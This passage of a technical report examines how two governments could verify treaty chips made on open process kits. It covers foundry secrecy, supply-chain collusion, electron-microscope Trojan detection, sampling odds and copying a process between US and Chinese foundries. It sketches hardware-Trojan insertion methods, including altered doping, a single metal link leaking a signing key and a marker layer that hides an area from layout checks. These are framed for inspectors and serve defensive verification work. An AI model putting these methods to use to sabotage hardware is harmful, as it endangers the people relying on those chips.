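A dishonest recipe could still weaken every component of one type. Thinner insulation under the gates would make the chips wear out early. A different implant dose could make a random number generator unreliable at high temperatures, which an attacker could exploit by heating the chip. Inspectors can look for such changes by comparing the silicon with the layer thicknesses and depths in SkyWater's kit. Seeing the recipe would not help them much, because it describes what the foundry meant to do. The factory's logs record what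 it did, but they come from the party under suspicion.

Process monitors, the test circuits between the dies, are a better source. The foundry could give both governments its measurements of these circuits for every wafer. Because it could forge the measurements, each government should take an uncut wafer and repeat some of them. IHP's *130nm BiCMOS Open Source PDK* includes measured transistor data for comparison.

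SkyWater exempts these test circuits from layout-versus-schematic checks by marking them with a special layer. The same marker inside the chip would hide an area from the check, so the governments should search the layout for it before they sign.

### Processes with published recipes

A few laboratories have published their recipes or tried to. Their processes are coarser than those of the open kits, so the same circuit takes up more silicon. If area grows with the square of the feature size, HEP's first security module would need roughly this much at older scales:

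| Feature size | Logic | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 µm | 1.3 mm² | 10.2 mm² |
| 0.35 µm | 9 mm² | 74 mm² |
| 1 µm | 77 mm² | 604 mm² |

These estimates are optimistic because older processes have fewer layers of wiring.

**University baseline processes** are standard recipes that a laboratory keeps running as a reliable base for its users' work. The University of California, Berkeley, published reports on its baseline, which had reached 0.35 micrometres by 2005. A security chip would fit at that scale if its designers cut the memory. Supply is the harder problem, because a university laboratory makes a few wafers at a time for research and rarely aims for a high yield of chips with hundreds of thousands of transistors. Stanford's teaching recipe is even further from production.

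LibreSilicon aimed for a one-micrometre process, according to *Trustless TEE*, a list of open kits on an online forum. In that process, a chip with HEP's logic and a tenth of its memory would cover nearly 140 square millimetres. Factories made processors about that large in the late 1980s, so such a chip is possible, but each wafer would hold few chips and many would be faulty. No foundry appears to offer the process.

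**Minimal Fab**, a Japanese system, replaces the usual factory with a row of small machines that process wafers half an inch across. The forum list includes an open kit for it, but an open kit need not contain the recipe. Its demonstration circuits seem mostly to have used features of several micrometres. At that feature size, even HEP's logic would not fit on a whole wafer, which has an area of only about 120 square millimetres. Minimal Fab's ability to project a pattern straight from a file, without a mask, would interest inspectors because it removes the mask house from the chain. But the operator could use a different file for every wafer.

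None of these processes is a realistic source of treaty chips today. Berkeley's comes closest technically, and a government that wanted a fully published process could pay to develop something similar for production. The two governments could also use such a laboratory for training. They could make a small chip with a known recipe, have one team alter a few implants, and see whether the other team can find the changes.

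### Why foundries keep these steps secret

The main commercial reason to keep a recipe secret is that it contains the results of years of experiments to raise the share of working chips, and a competitor that obtained it could skip many of them. This reason is strong at the leading edge but weaker for SKY130, which SkyWater describes as a mature process that Cypress Semiconductor developed before SkyWater became a separate company. Any recipient, including a rival government, would also have to adjust the recipe to its own machines.

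Foundries also hold other companies' secrets. A recipe may include settings from an equipment maker, and optical correction usually depends on licensed software and on models fitted to it. A foundry can't release these without permission. The derivation rules and fill scripts are more likely to be its own work, so this reason doesn't justify withholding them.

A third concern is that customers might treat a published recipe as a promise, which would make it harder for foundries to retune their processes as machines age and materials change. A foundry could avoid this by disclosing only the version it used for one treaty run.

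Security is the least convincing reason for withholding mask data in this case. The data might help an attacker find space for a Trojan, but the attacker governments fear most is the foundry or the state behind it, which already has the data. Counterfeiters would gain little because the layout is already public.

Much of this material doesn't have to be public. Experts from both governments could study it at the foundry under a confidentiality agreement, although other countries would then have to trust their findings. The governments should start by asking for the derivation rules, the fill script and the signed hashes, which the foundry can share with little loss. They should press for the mask data next. The recipe is the hardest to obtain and the least useful for inspection, so it is worth a long negotiation only if a government plans to make the chip in its own factory.

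### Collusion in the supply chain

Companies other than the foundry also handle the files and the wafers, so they are suspects too. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, treat every contact between the design and an untrusted party as a vulnerability. They note that nobody had defined a formal process for ensuring trust along the whole chain, and that no one had reported a hardware Trojan in the wild. The lack of reported Trojans is some reassurance for ordinary buyers, but few of them have had an adversary with as much to gain as a state cheating on a treaty.

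*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, ranks the danger from different groups of conspirators. If the designer, the integrator who combines the design's parts, and the manufacturer work together to insert Trojans, the threat scores ten out of ten. It falls to eight if the manufacturer is honest and to six if the designer is. Rekhi and colleagues consider the designer more dangerous because they know the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that tests will almost never set off, whereas a manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout. They stress that the scores only rank the threats and don't measure how much they differ.

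The ranking of which parties are most dangerous probably changes for a verification chip. Its source code is public, so the foundry knows the circuit as well as the designers do, and both governments have checked the designers' work. The foundry is then the most dangerous party even without accomplices, who would mostly just leave fewer people to report tampering.

An independent mask house is one such witness. It has its own copy of the files and knows how many masks it made, so it could report a mismatch or a second set. It is no use if it belongs to the foundry or answers to the same state. The governments could choose a mask house in a third country and have it send both of them the hashes of the files it received. It could vouch only for its own masks, since the foundry might order others elsewhere.

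A dishonest shuttle organiser could confirm the wrong hash or tell the foundry which wafers the inspectors would receive, which is another reason to pay for a dedicated run. The governments should also avoid involving more companies without good reason. For example, IHP offers SG13G2 with copper wiring from another manufacturer, X-FAB, but a chip with ordinary aluminium wiring needs only IHP.

Rekhi and colleagues also consider testing critical, because a corrupt tester can let altered chips through. Each government should therefore test the chips itself.

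Collusion between the foundry and one government's own designers would be harder to prevent. The designers could place two harmless-looking wires close together, one carrying part of the signing key and the other leading to an output. The layout would pass every check. The foundry could then join the wires with a single extra piece of metal, far less than a complete Trojan would need. Reviewers can make this harder by questioning any wire that runs near the key without a clear purpose. If they miss the wire, the only evidence will be one small connection on one layer, which inspectors will find only if they examine that layer across the whole chip.

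## Checking finished chips against the published layout

Inspectors pick dies at random, take them apart, photograph the circuitry with an electron microscope and compare the photographs with the layout that both governments signed. The open kits' features are large enough that this should reveal nearly any cell that was added or replaced with one that looks different. It will miss some changes that barely alter a chip's appearance, and it gives only statistical evidence about unopened dies.

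### From die to photograph

Each government should draw its own samples from the numbered dies after delivery, so that the foundry cannot know in advance which ones will be checked. The samples should include packaged chips, because a dishonest packaging company could hand over genuine loose dies and package different ones.

Inspecting a packaged chip starts with dissolving the package in acid. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, used fuming nitric acid to remove the epoxy around a smart-card chip. They approached the transistors from the back, where only silicon covered them, because from the front they would have had to strip the wiring layer by layer. They polished the silicon down to one or two micrometres thick on a machine that follows the slight curve of the die.

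A scanning electron microscope sweeps a narrow beam across the surface and records the electrons that come back from each point. It covers the chip in a grid of small images, or tiles, which software stitches together. Smaller tiles and longer exposures give sharper pictures but take more time. Vashistha and colleagues give these times for a die 1.5 millimetres square:

| Width of a tile | Width of a pixel | 3.2 µs per pixel | 10 µs per pixel | 32 µs per pixel |
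|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 µm | 244 nm | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 100 µm | 49 nm | 52 minutes | 5 hours | 11 hours |
| 20 µm | 10 nm | 22 hours | 5.5 days | 11 days |

University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) covers the same method and lists a die this size as 130-nanometre technology. A verification chip of ten square millimetres has 4.4 times the area of that die, so scanning it in 100-micrometre tiles would take between four hours and two days.

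### From photograph to list of mismatches

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, compared such photographs with design files. The team, mostly from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, removed the silicon from the back by milling and then etching. The comparison went as follows:

- Software reads the position, size and type of every cell from the GDSII file.
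- It mirrors and rotates the layout, because the microscope views the chip from behind. It also corrects for stitching errors, which turn the picture of the chip into a slight trapezoid.
- It cuts out a picture of each cell.
- Where the layout has a filler cell, it looks for bright dots. These are vias, the metal plugs that connect transistors to the wiring, and their presence means that the chip has a working cell there.
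- Where the layout has a working cell, it compares the picture with that of another cell of the same type, first as a whole and then by the positions of the vias.
- An analyst looks at every cell the software has flagged.

Many mismatches have innocent causes, such as fill, optical correction or dust. Foundries may also move or resize a cell to raise yield. Vashistha and colleagues assume the foundry would tell the designers about such changes, but a treaty should require it to do so before anyone makes the masks.

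Opening several dies makes the review easier because dust lands in random places, while a change on a mask shows up at the same spot on every die printed from it. A mismatch on only one die is probably dust, but it could be a Trojan that the foundry put into only part of the batch, so inspectors should clean and rephotograph each such spot before they dismiss it.

### What open cell layouts add

Puschner and colleagues used the first copy of each cell on the chip as the reference and looked for copies that differed from it, rather than comparing the cells with their published shapes. The public dataset from Puschner, Moos and colleagues, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, contains only the outlines of the cells, under anonymous names.

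For a chip made with ICsprout's kit as first released, inspectors would have to rely on the same comparison between copies of a cell. This method cannot check a cell that occurs only once, and the 40- and 28-nanometre chips in the dataset each contain at least one such cell.

With open cell layouts, inspectors can take the reference from the kit. Dorschel and colleagues, who reanalysed the dataset in 2026, point out that designers who know the via positions in each cell can derive their references from them without taking a sample chip apart. Two governments could prepare and agree on the references before the foundry makes any wafers. The foundry could then not influence the references, and a cell that occurs once would be as easy to check as one that occurs 2,000 times.

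Open layouts also help train image-recognition software, which needs many images with the correct outlines marked. Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, describe how hard such images are to get for confidential chips. They had 505 small images of a smart-card chip and had to mark the outlines with another program, which was 99 percent accurate on metal but only 86 percent accurate on polysilicon. They used these pairs of images and outlines to train a generator, which produced 5,000 artificial pairs. Recognition software trained only on the artificial pairs did better on real images than software trained on 350 real pairs.

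This cleverly solves a problem that an open chip mostly avoids. Inspectors can overlay the published layout on their photographs and get the outlines for the whole chip at once. The two governments can also exchange photographs and trained software freely, so each can test the other's tools on the same die.

### The 2023 test

Puschner and colleagues split into two groups. A red team made ten changes to the design files for each of four chips, and a blue team tried to find them without knowing where they were. Changing the files instead of the chips was equivalent for the comparison and avoided the cost of manufacturing altered chips. On each chip, four changes simulated replacing filler with a logic cell, and the other six simulated swapping one working cell for another. In all, the red team changed 40 of 3.4 million cells.

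| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area checked | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
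| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Replaced cells found by Dorschel and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Their false alarms | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, and traced 161 problem cells to dust or debris. Help Net Security's *How to combat hardware Trojans by detecting microchip manipulations* reports that the team thinks a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would give better results.

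Dorschel and colleagues have since found all 24 replaced cells in the same photographs, including the three missed earlier, and did the computing on a laptop. They estimate that each chip needs two to four hours of manual review. Their method raised far fewer false alarms than the older one at 90 and 28 nanometres, slightly more at 40, and an unmanageable number at 65, where it mistook bright flaws in the photographs for vias. The older method raised only six false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip, so they recommend using both.

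The red team chose its cells at random, so neither result measures how well inspectors would do against a state, which would choose the cells that are hardest to spot.

### From 90 nanometres to 130 and 180

Larger features should make this check easier. Becker, a member of the 2023 team, told the trade fair COMPAMED that image quality deteriorates as the technology shrinks, which makes subtle changes harder to detect. The team found all 30 changes on the three older chips. That is strong evidence, but at 95 percent confidence it is still compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10 percent.

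The number of false alarms depends on more than feature size. The 90-nanometre chip had 136 false alarms for replaced cells and the 65-nanometre chip only six, so the condition of the sample and the design of the cells probably matter as much. At the 90-nanometre chip's rate, the 135,258-cell SKY130 encryption block from the layout tutorial would produce about 40 false alarms, which an analyst could review in a day.

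The microscope time is also manageable. Imaging the 90-nanometre chip took about 16 hours per square millimetre, so ten square millimetres would take nearly a week. Features at 130 nanometres are about 1.4 times as wide, so the same level of detail needs only about half as many pixels, which cuts the time to three or four days. At 180 nanometres, each square millimetre would take less time, but the same circuit would cover a larger area. Thirty dies at 130 nanometres would take one microscope about three months, and a government could shorten that by using several microscopes.

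Nobody seems to have published a test like the 2023 one on a chip designed with an open kit. Two governments could run one cheaply on a Tiny Tapeout chip. One team would alter the published layout in ten places, and the other would try to find the changes. Unlike the 2023 red team, the team making the changes should pick those it considers hardest to see.

### Wiring and memory

A photograph from the back shows the transistors and the vias that touch them, but little of the wiring above. A foundry could use a single piece of metal to connect part of the signing key to an output, and the photograph would not show it. To find that connection, inspectors have to grind down other dies from the front and photograph each metal layer in turn.

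Stripping a chip layer by layer is slower and uses up more chips. Vashistha and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a complete circuit takes months and 50 to 100 samples, because a laboratory ruins many before it finds the right way to strip each layer. A typical order from IHP contains only 20 or 40 dies. Inspectors who know the layout don't have to reconstruct the circuit, and they could practise on cheaper chips from the same process, so they would probably need far fewer samples, though they should still order spares.

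Software for tracing the wires has improved quickly. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) adapted a general image-recognition model from Meta to photographs of metal layers. They used 14 chips with features from 200 down to 20 nanometres, a range that includes all the open kits' processes. Their error rate counts wires that the software wrongly joined, broke, invented or missed. On seven chips left out of training, the model's error rate was 5.5 percent, against 22 percent for the best earlier method they could reproduce. The model's rate was 0.6 percent when they trained it on images from all 14 chips.

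For a verification chip, the lower figure of 0.6 percent is more relevant, since inspectors can use the open layout to train on the chip itself. But a chip has so many wires that even this rate means a long list to review. A real extra connection would look just like one the software reported by mistakenly joining two wires, so a person has to check every flagged connection against the photograph.

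The 2023 results also don't cover memory. All About Circuits notes that the team looked for deviations only within the standard-cell area. A security module like HEP's is mostly memory. Inspectors could photograph the memory in the same way and compare it with the macro's published layout, but there is less evidence on how well that works.

### Changes that leave little or no trace

Even a perfect comparison of shapes would miss some Trojans. Huang (2023) warns in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* that neither ordinary electron microscopy nor X-rays would show a change in a transistor's doping.

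Dorschel and colleagues found that all four libraries in the 2023 dataset contained some cells with different functions that look the same, or almost the same, in photographs taken from the back of the chip. They also showed that designers can leave the worst of these cells out of a 28-nanometre chip with almost no effect on its area, speed or power. Two governments could study the open library in advance and ban such cells from the verification chip.

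Special electron-microscope techniques can make differences in doping visible. Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging an entire die well this way would be expensive and difficult. Inspectors could image only the parts where a small change would do the most harm, such as the random number generator, the storage for the signing key and the circuit that approves a measurement. They would also need to know what doping to expect, which is one more reason to press GlobalFoundries for its rules on implant masks.

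Electrical measurements provide a second check, because a change in doping is useful to an attacker only if it affects a transistor's speed, leakage or switching voltage. Vashistha and colleagues judge that measuring power and delay can detect changes such as thinned wires, which their own microscope method could not yet detect. A change to one transistor may still be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between chips.

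### Checks that leave the chip in one piece

Destructive inspection says nothing directly about the chip that is running in a data centre. Several other methods do, but they show much less.

| Method | Finest detail | Coverage | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared through the back | About 1 µm | Whole die | None, if the package leaves the back exposed |
| Tabletop X-ray imaging | 160 nm, in three dimensions | Several layers, slowly | Needs thinning and a metal coating |
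| Magnetic imaging with a diamond | 5 to 10 µm | 3.7 mm square at once | Researchers opened the package |
| Electromagnetic probe | 60 µm | One point at a time | None |
| Power measurement | No position at all | Whole chip in one reading | None |

Infrared imaging is the most promising way to check chips in service. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths just over 1,000 nanometres, and an ordinary digital camera can detect that light once its infrared filter is removed. Huang photographed chips through their backs while they were still attached to circuit boards. The images showed the number and size of the memories and other large blocks, but at about a micrometre per pixel they could not resolve single gates on modern chips.

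The same camera should show more detail on chips made with the open kits' processes. The cells in SKY130's standard high-density library are 2.72 micrometres tall, and those in GF180MCU's two libraries are 3.92 and 5.04 micrometres tall. Each cell would cover a few pixels, so inspectors might be able to tell a patch of filler from a patch of logic, though they would not see the transistors inside.

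Huang suggests combining the camera with a self-test built into the chip. A Trojan could include extra circuitry to fake the correct answers, but if the test mixes in enough of the chip's internal state, that circuitry has to be large enough to show up in infrared. Huang estimates that a few bits of state would be enough even at 28 nanometres. An open design makes this easier because inspectors know what each part of the image should contain.

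The governments would have to order a package that leaves the back of the die exposed, which is common in phones. They could then photograph every chip in infrared before the draw. If a chip in a data centre later looked different from the ones inspectors had opened, the governments would know that somebody had replaced it or made a large change to it.

**X-ray imaging** can resolve much finer detail. According to Huang, the most powerful form can show the pattern of transistors, but it needs a particle accelerator the size of a building. *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative that fits in an ordinary laboratory. An electron beam strikes a thin platinum film on the back of the chip and produces X-rays from a tiny spot, and a very cold detector on the other side measures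 how many get through. The team reconstructed three wiring layers and three via layers of a 130-nanometre chip, with features as small as 160 nanometres, and compared them with the GDSII file. The images also showed the foundry's fill, which the file did not contain.

The instrument was slow, and its detector had to become more efficient before imaging could reach practical speeds (Szypryt, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022, *A tabletop x-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*). A planned version with 3,000 sensors should be up to 60 times faster (Szypryt, Bennett and colleagues, 2022, *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography*). Nakamura and colleagues also had to thin the silicon to less than ten micrometres, so the chip probably could not go back into service.

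Verification chips would also be harder to image with tabletop X-rays than Nakamura and colleagues' chip, which had copper wires. Copper absorbs far more X-rays than the glass around it, but the open kits usually use aluminium, which absorbs only slightly more than glass. Imaging speed rises with the square of the difference in absorption, so aluminium wires would take vastly longer to image. Tabletop X-ray imaging is therefore unlikely to replace grinding for these chips soon.

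**Electrical and magnetic tests** can cover every chip, and they respond to what the circuit does instead of how it looks. Power measurements give one reading for the whole chip, so noise can easily hide a small Trojan. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* describes a finer method that uses a diamond on top of the chip to reveal the magnetic fields of the currents below. The paper reports detecting Trojans whose trigger took up as little as 0.5 percent of the logic. The tests used a programmable chip as a stand-in for a manufactured one.

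The SKY130 encryption block has 38,020 cells besides filler, and 0.5 percent of those is 190. A Trojan that swaps two or three cells would be far too small for the magnetic test to detect, although a microscope might well find it. The magnetic test is more useful for detecting a large addition in a chip that nobody is allowed to open.

### How many dies to open

Suppose a batch of N dies contains k altered ones, and inspectors open n at random. If inspection never misses, their chance of catching at least one is

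1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no altered die.

If two dies in a batch of 20 have been altered and inspectors open ten, C(18, 10) = 43,758 of the C(20, 10) = 184,756 possible samples contain no altered dies, so the inspectors have a 76 percent chance of finding at least one. If 100 dies in a batch of 1,000 have been altered, opening only 30 gives them a chance of about 96 percent and leaves 970 chips to use instead of ten.

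Real inspections sometimes miss. If inspectors recognise an altered die with probability d, a sample that contains j altered dies gets past them with probability (1−d)^j. Their chance of catching at least one becomes

1 − Σ (1−d)^j × C(k, j) × C(N−k, n−j) / C(N, n)

with the sum running over every possible j. The table compares perfect inspection with d = 0.9, about the lowest rate compatible with the 30 successes on the older chips in 2023, and with a much poorer d = 0.5.

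| Dies in batch | Altered | Opened | Never misses | Finds 90% | Finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 76% | 71% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 96% | 94% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 65% | 61% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 80 | 8% | 7% | 4% |

These figures assume that inspectors have an independent chance of spotting the change on each die. That is reasonable if they miss changes because of dust or a blurred tile. If the method cannot show the change, as with a change in doping in an ordinary photograph, they will miss it on every die.

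If a government opens 80 chips from an order of 1,000 and finds no Trojan, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 36 of the 1,000 are altered. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a few altered chips could do. The last row corrects a claim by Vashistha and colleagues, who write that the government can be 95 percent confident that the other 920 chips are clean, but a sample of 80 would miss a single altered chip 92 percent of the time.

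Random sampling matters less if the foundry has altered its only set of masks. On a shared run, the exposure machine repeats the same rectangle across every wafer, and that rectangle normally holds one copy of the treaty chip. A change on the mask therefore appears in every copy, and opening one chip is enough to find it if the inspection doesn't miss it. Inspectors can open a few more in case a photograph is bad.

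On a dedicated run, the rectangle would hold dozens of copies of a small chip, and the foundry could alter just one of them without making a second set of masks. With 50 copies, 2 percent of the dies would carry the Trojan. If inspectors drew 50 dies at random from a batch of 1,000, they would have only about a 65 percent chance of including an altered one. Opening one die from each of the 50 positions would guarantee that they included one.

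The same reasoning applies to a second set of masks. A foundry would most easily use such a set for whole wafers, so inspectors should open at least one die from every wafer. To do that, they need a reliable record of where each die came from, which is another reason to number and seal the wafers before anyone cuts them. The foundry could still change masks partway through a wafer, so the inspectors should also open some dies at random.

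## Making the same chip in a rival state's foundry

A government can become fairly confident in chips from a foreign factory by opening dies, but it still depends on that factory to supply them. It could make its own copies instead. "Making the same chip" can mean ordering the same layout again from the same foundry, porting the RTL to another foundry's kit, or copying the manufacturing process in a second factory and using the original layout there.

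| | What stays the same | What it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Layout, masks and foundry | A foundry that has kept the masks and still runs the process | That the foundry makes the chip consistently |
| Porting | RTL and firmware | A second open kit, new memories and a new layout | That two unrelated factories' chips give the same results |
| Copying the process | Layout and, as nearly as possible, the process | The recipe, suitable machines and at least a year | That two factories turn the same shapes into the same chip |

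### Ordering the same chip again

Reordering from the same foundry is cheap because the customer has already paid for the masks. It does not reduce dependence on that foundry, since a Trojan on a mask will appear in every batch printed from it. Inspectors can still catch a foundry that began cheating after the first inspection by comparing the new dies with their photographs of the old ones.

A buyer who reorders a part can also receive a different chip without anyone cheating. Cypress Semiconductor, which owned the Minnesota factory before SkyWater did, told customers in *Qualification of Manufacturing Changes for MBR3 and PSoC 4000 Product Families* (2014) that a factory in Shanghai would also start making 30 of its parts. The part numbers and datasheets stayed the same, and only the lot number on the package identified the factory. In *Qualification of Fab 25 with the Copper (Cu) BEOL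 Process* (2018), Cypress approved copper wiring for some of the same products at its factory in Texas. Manufacturers etch aluminium wires out of a sheet of metal but make copper ones by filling trenches, so the two versions need different masks.

Most buyers care only that the part works as before. In *Introduction of an additional wafer production site at HHGrace Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation* (2021), Infineon told customers that it would take 30 days' silence as acceptance of the change. A contract for treaty chips should instead name the factory, the masks and the wiring metal, and require both governments to sign before any of these can change.

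### Porting the design to another kit

To port a chip, engineers run the same RTL through the layout tools with a different foundry's kit. The firmware, the test inputs and any proofs about the RTL carry over. Nearly everything physical changes:

| Part of the chip | What changes in a port |
|---|---|
| Logic | Different cells, and so a different netlist |
| Working memory | Block sizes, connections and access times |
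| Permanent memory | The type available, if there is one |
| Random number generator | Its analogue parts, which need a new design and new measurements |
| Supply voltage | Typically 1.8 volts on SKY130, 1.2 on IHP's processes and 3.3 or 5 on GF180MCU |
| Input/output | Cells, voltages and the positions of the connections |
| Timing | The clock network and the top speed |
| Area | Everything, since cells and wires differ in size |

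Memory usually needs the most thought. Going by the sizes Yazici lists, two of IHP's largest ready-made blocks make a 32-kilobyte memory. The same memory takes 32 one-kilobyte blocks like the one volunteers contributed to the GlobalFoundries kit, plus logic to choose between them. If the new memory also needs an extra clock cycle to return data, the processor has to wait, and the two chips' timing no longer matches even though both work correctly. Designers can avoid this by adding the same delay to the faster memory.

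A circuit board built for a SKY130 chip may also need new power supplies before it can take a replacement from another foundry, because the replacement may run on different voltages. Google and SkyWater (2020) list 1.8 volts for SKY130's internal logic and 5 volts for its external connections.

Tiny Tapeout's move from SKY130 to GF180MCU, which has about half the density, shows roughly how much effort it takes to port a chip to another foundry. Tillitis, a Swedish maker of security keys, paid for the work, which Tiny Tapeout (2025) divided into four packages. The first was to get the simplest possible chip through the submission process. The second was a digital-only version of the usual shared chip, planned for October or November 2025. Tiny Tapeout had a working chip before June 2026, so a small team can port a familiar digital design in about a year.

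A security chip would take longer because of its memory and random number generator. Tillitis has started on the memory by supporting a chip that tests SRAM and eFuses (tiny links that a chip can blow once to store a bit permanently). The chip is listed among the designs in wafer.space's *ws run1*.

The main advantage of porting is that a government needs nobody's permission. It can download a kit for a foundry it controls and produce a chip from the agreed RTL, even during a dispute. But porting requires a second layout, which both governments have to rebuild, check against the RTL and sign. Inspectors also can't compare the two chips by overlaying photographs, because the shapes on them don't match.

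### Looking for one design on Western and Chinese kits

Several small designs have already gone to more than one Western foundry. Uri Shaked's USB serial device is on Tiny Tapeout's *tinytapeout ihp 0p1*, made by IHP, and on its test chip for GF180MCU. Michael Bell submitted TinyQV, a small RISC-V processor, to Tiny Tapeout's second IHP run and a version of it to wafer.space. The chips from that IHP run won't go to customers, but IHP lends samples from the public project that paid for them. A laboratory could borrow one, obtain a wafer.space die, and try comparing the two makers' versions of TinyQV for very little money.

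Neither example involves a Chinese foundry. The closest example that does is *retroSoC*, an open framework for building small processors. Its smallest version has a 32-bit RISC-V core and fewer than 10,000 cells, and is specified to run at 16 to 64 megahertz on processes that include ICsprout's 55-nanometre process, IHP's process, SKY130 and a 110-nanometre process from SMIC, China's largest foundry. The specification doesn't establish that anyone has made the chip in all four.

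ICsprout's process has produced a working processor, but nobody seems to have published measurements of chips made from the same RTL on that process and on a Western one. Two friendly universities could make and measure the smallest retroSoC on both. This would be a more useful rehearsal for an agreement between the United States and China than another port between Western kits, because it would also show how far a foreign team can get with ICsprout's incomplete files.

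### Copying a process: Cypress in Shanghai

Porting a design to another foundry's process changes its layout, so the two governments end up with different chips. To make the same layout in both factories, one factory has to transfer its manufacturing process to the other. An open process design kit isn't enough for this because it doesn't include the manufacturing recipe. Cypress has made such transfers commercially with two Shanghai foundries.

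Cypress's first partner was Grace Semiconductor. In a December 2005 agreement, Cypress was to transfer the processes for its PSoC programmable chips, image sensors, wireless USB chips and computer clocks in return for preferential access to Grace's production capacity. Vision Systems Design's *Cypress launches flexible manufacturing strategy* (2005) adds that Cypress would send manufacturing experts to Shanghai, and that Grace would begin with PSoC chips on a process called S4. S4 was already an old process. Cypress's qualification report *QTP#071104* describes it as a 0.35-micrometre process with two metal layers, whereas SKY130 has five and an extra layer for short local connections.

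In December 2006 Cypress licensed its 0.13-micrometre SONOS technology, the closer relative of SKY130, to the foundry Hua Hong NEC. SONOS is a type of flash memory that stores a bit as charge trapped in a layer of silicon nitride. The two companies presented it as suitable for smart cards and microcontrollers in *Hua Hong NEC Establishes NVM Technical Cooperation Relationship with Cypress* (2007).

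Hua Hong NEC and Cypress worked together for 14 months to get Cypress's 0.13-micron memory technology running at Hua Hong NEC's foundry. According to *Hua Hong NEC Completes 0.13-Micron NVM Technology License From Cypress* (2008), a joint announcement, the foundry installed new machines, transferred the process and checked the flash memory block. It then passed all the qualification tests with yields comparable to Cypress's own. The companies had good reason to present the project favorably, but they also reported that several products were already moving into manufacture.

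Fourteen months looks quick for a foundry that started without the right machines. Cypress needed about as long to move production between its own factories. In March 2015 it announced that it would qualify its 130-nanometre SONOS products in Texas, and it expected the first shipments in May 2016 and the last in the second half of 2017 (Cypress, 2016). Two rival governments should therefore allow at least about a year, even if both foundries cooperate fully. A factory that had to work out the recipe from the published device models and layer thicknesses would probably need much longer.

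### How closely the Shanghai process matches SKY130

SKY130 used to be called S8. SkyWater PDK's *Previous Nomenclature* explains that S8 stood for the eighth generation of Cypress's SONOS technology, and Cypress (2007) described S8 as its 0.13-micrometre embedded flash technology. Two months earlier, Cypress had licensed a process with the same memory and feature size to Hua Hong NEC. That process was almost certainly S8 or a version of it, although neither announcement of the licence uses the name.

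The announcements don't make clear how much of S8 went to Shanghai. Both companies advertised the memory as needing few extra masks, so Hua Hong NEC may have added it to its own transistors. In that case, a SKY130 layout would produce a different chip there or break the foundry's design rules.

Later products suggest a closer match. Cypress classed the PSoC 4000, 4100 and 4200 chips and the MBR3 touch controllers as 130-nanometre SONOS products. In 2014 it approved HHGrace, the company formed when Hua Hong NEC and Grace merged, to make the PSoC 4000 and MBR3 alongside its Minnesota factory. It promised customers that parts from the two factories were completely compatible in function and electrical behaviour. Cypress sold the Minnesota factory to SkyWater's owners for $30 million in 2017 (Cypress, 2017), and Infineon bought Cypress in 2020. By the end of 2021 Infineon had three approved sources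 for 53 versions of the PSoC 4100 and 4200: its own factory in Texas, SkyWater in Minnesota and HHGrace in Shanghai.

An American foundry and a Chinese one were both qualified to make the same 130-nanometre chips, and the American one made them on the family of processes that Google later opened to the public. Two factories with very different transistors would find it hard to match each other's electrical behaviour, so the Shanghai foundry probably runs a close relative of SKY130. But Infineon's promise of "no change in form, fit and function" covers how the part behaves. It allows for different masks, as Cypress's switch to copper wiring shows.

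There are other reasons for caution. S8 had several variants with different high-voltage transistors and capacitors, and SkyWater may have adjusted its process since 2017. The Shanghai factory, Fab 3, belonged to Grace before the merger, so it may have received the process from Hua Hong NEC or directly from Cypress.

A government could settle much of this for the price of some microcontrollers, by buying the same PSoC part from Minnesota and Shanghai lots, opening both and photographing them. If the transistors and wires match shape for shape, the Shanghai factory can very probably make a chip from a layout drawn to SkyWater's rules, perhaps with small changes. If they don't match, the plan could still work, but HHGrace would first have to publish or share its own rules.

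A match would matter because no other known pair of foundries would let the United States and China each make the same open layout at home. The Shanghai factory would also have the flash memory that SkyWater's open kit leaves empty. HHGrace would still have to compute its own implant masks and optical corrections, and the governments would need consent from the companies that own the technology. Any further transfer of the recipe would need export approval, since the exemption for published kits wouldn't cover it.

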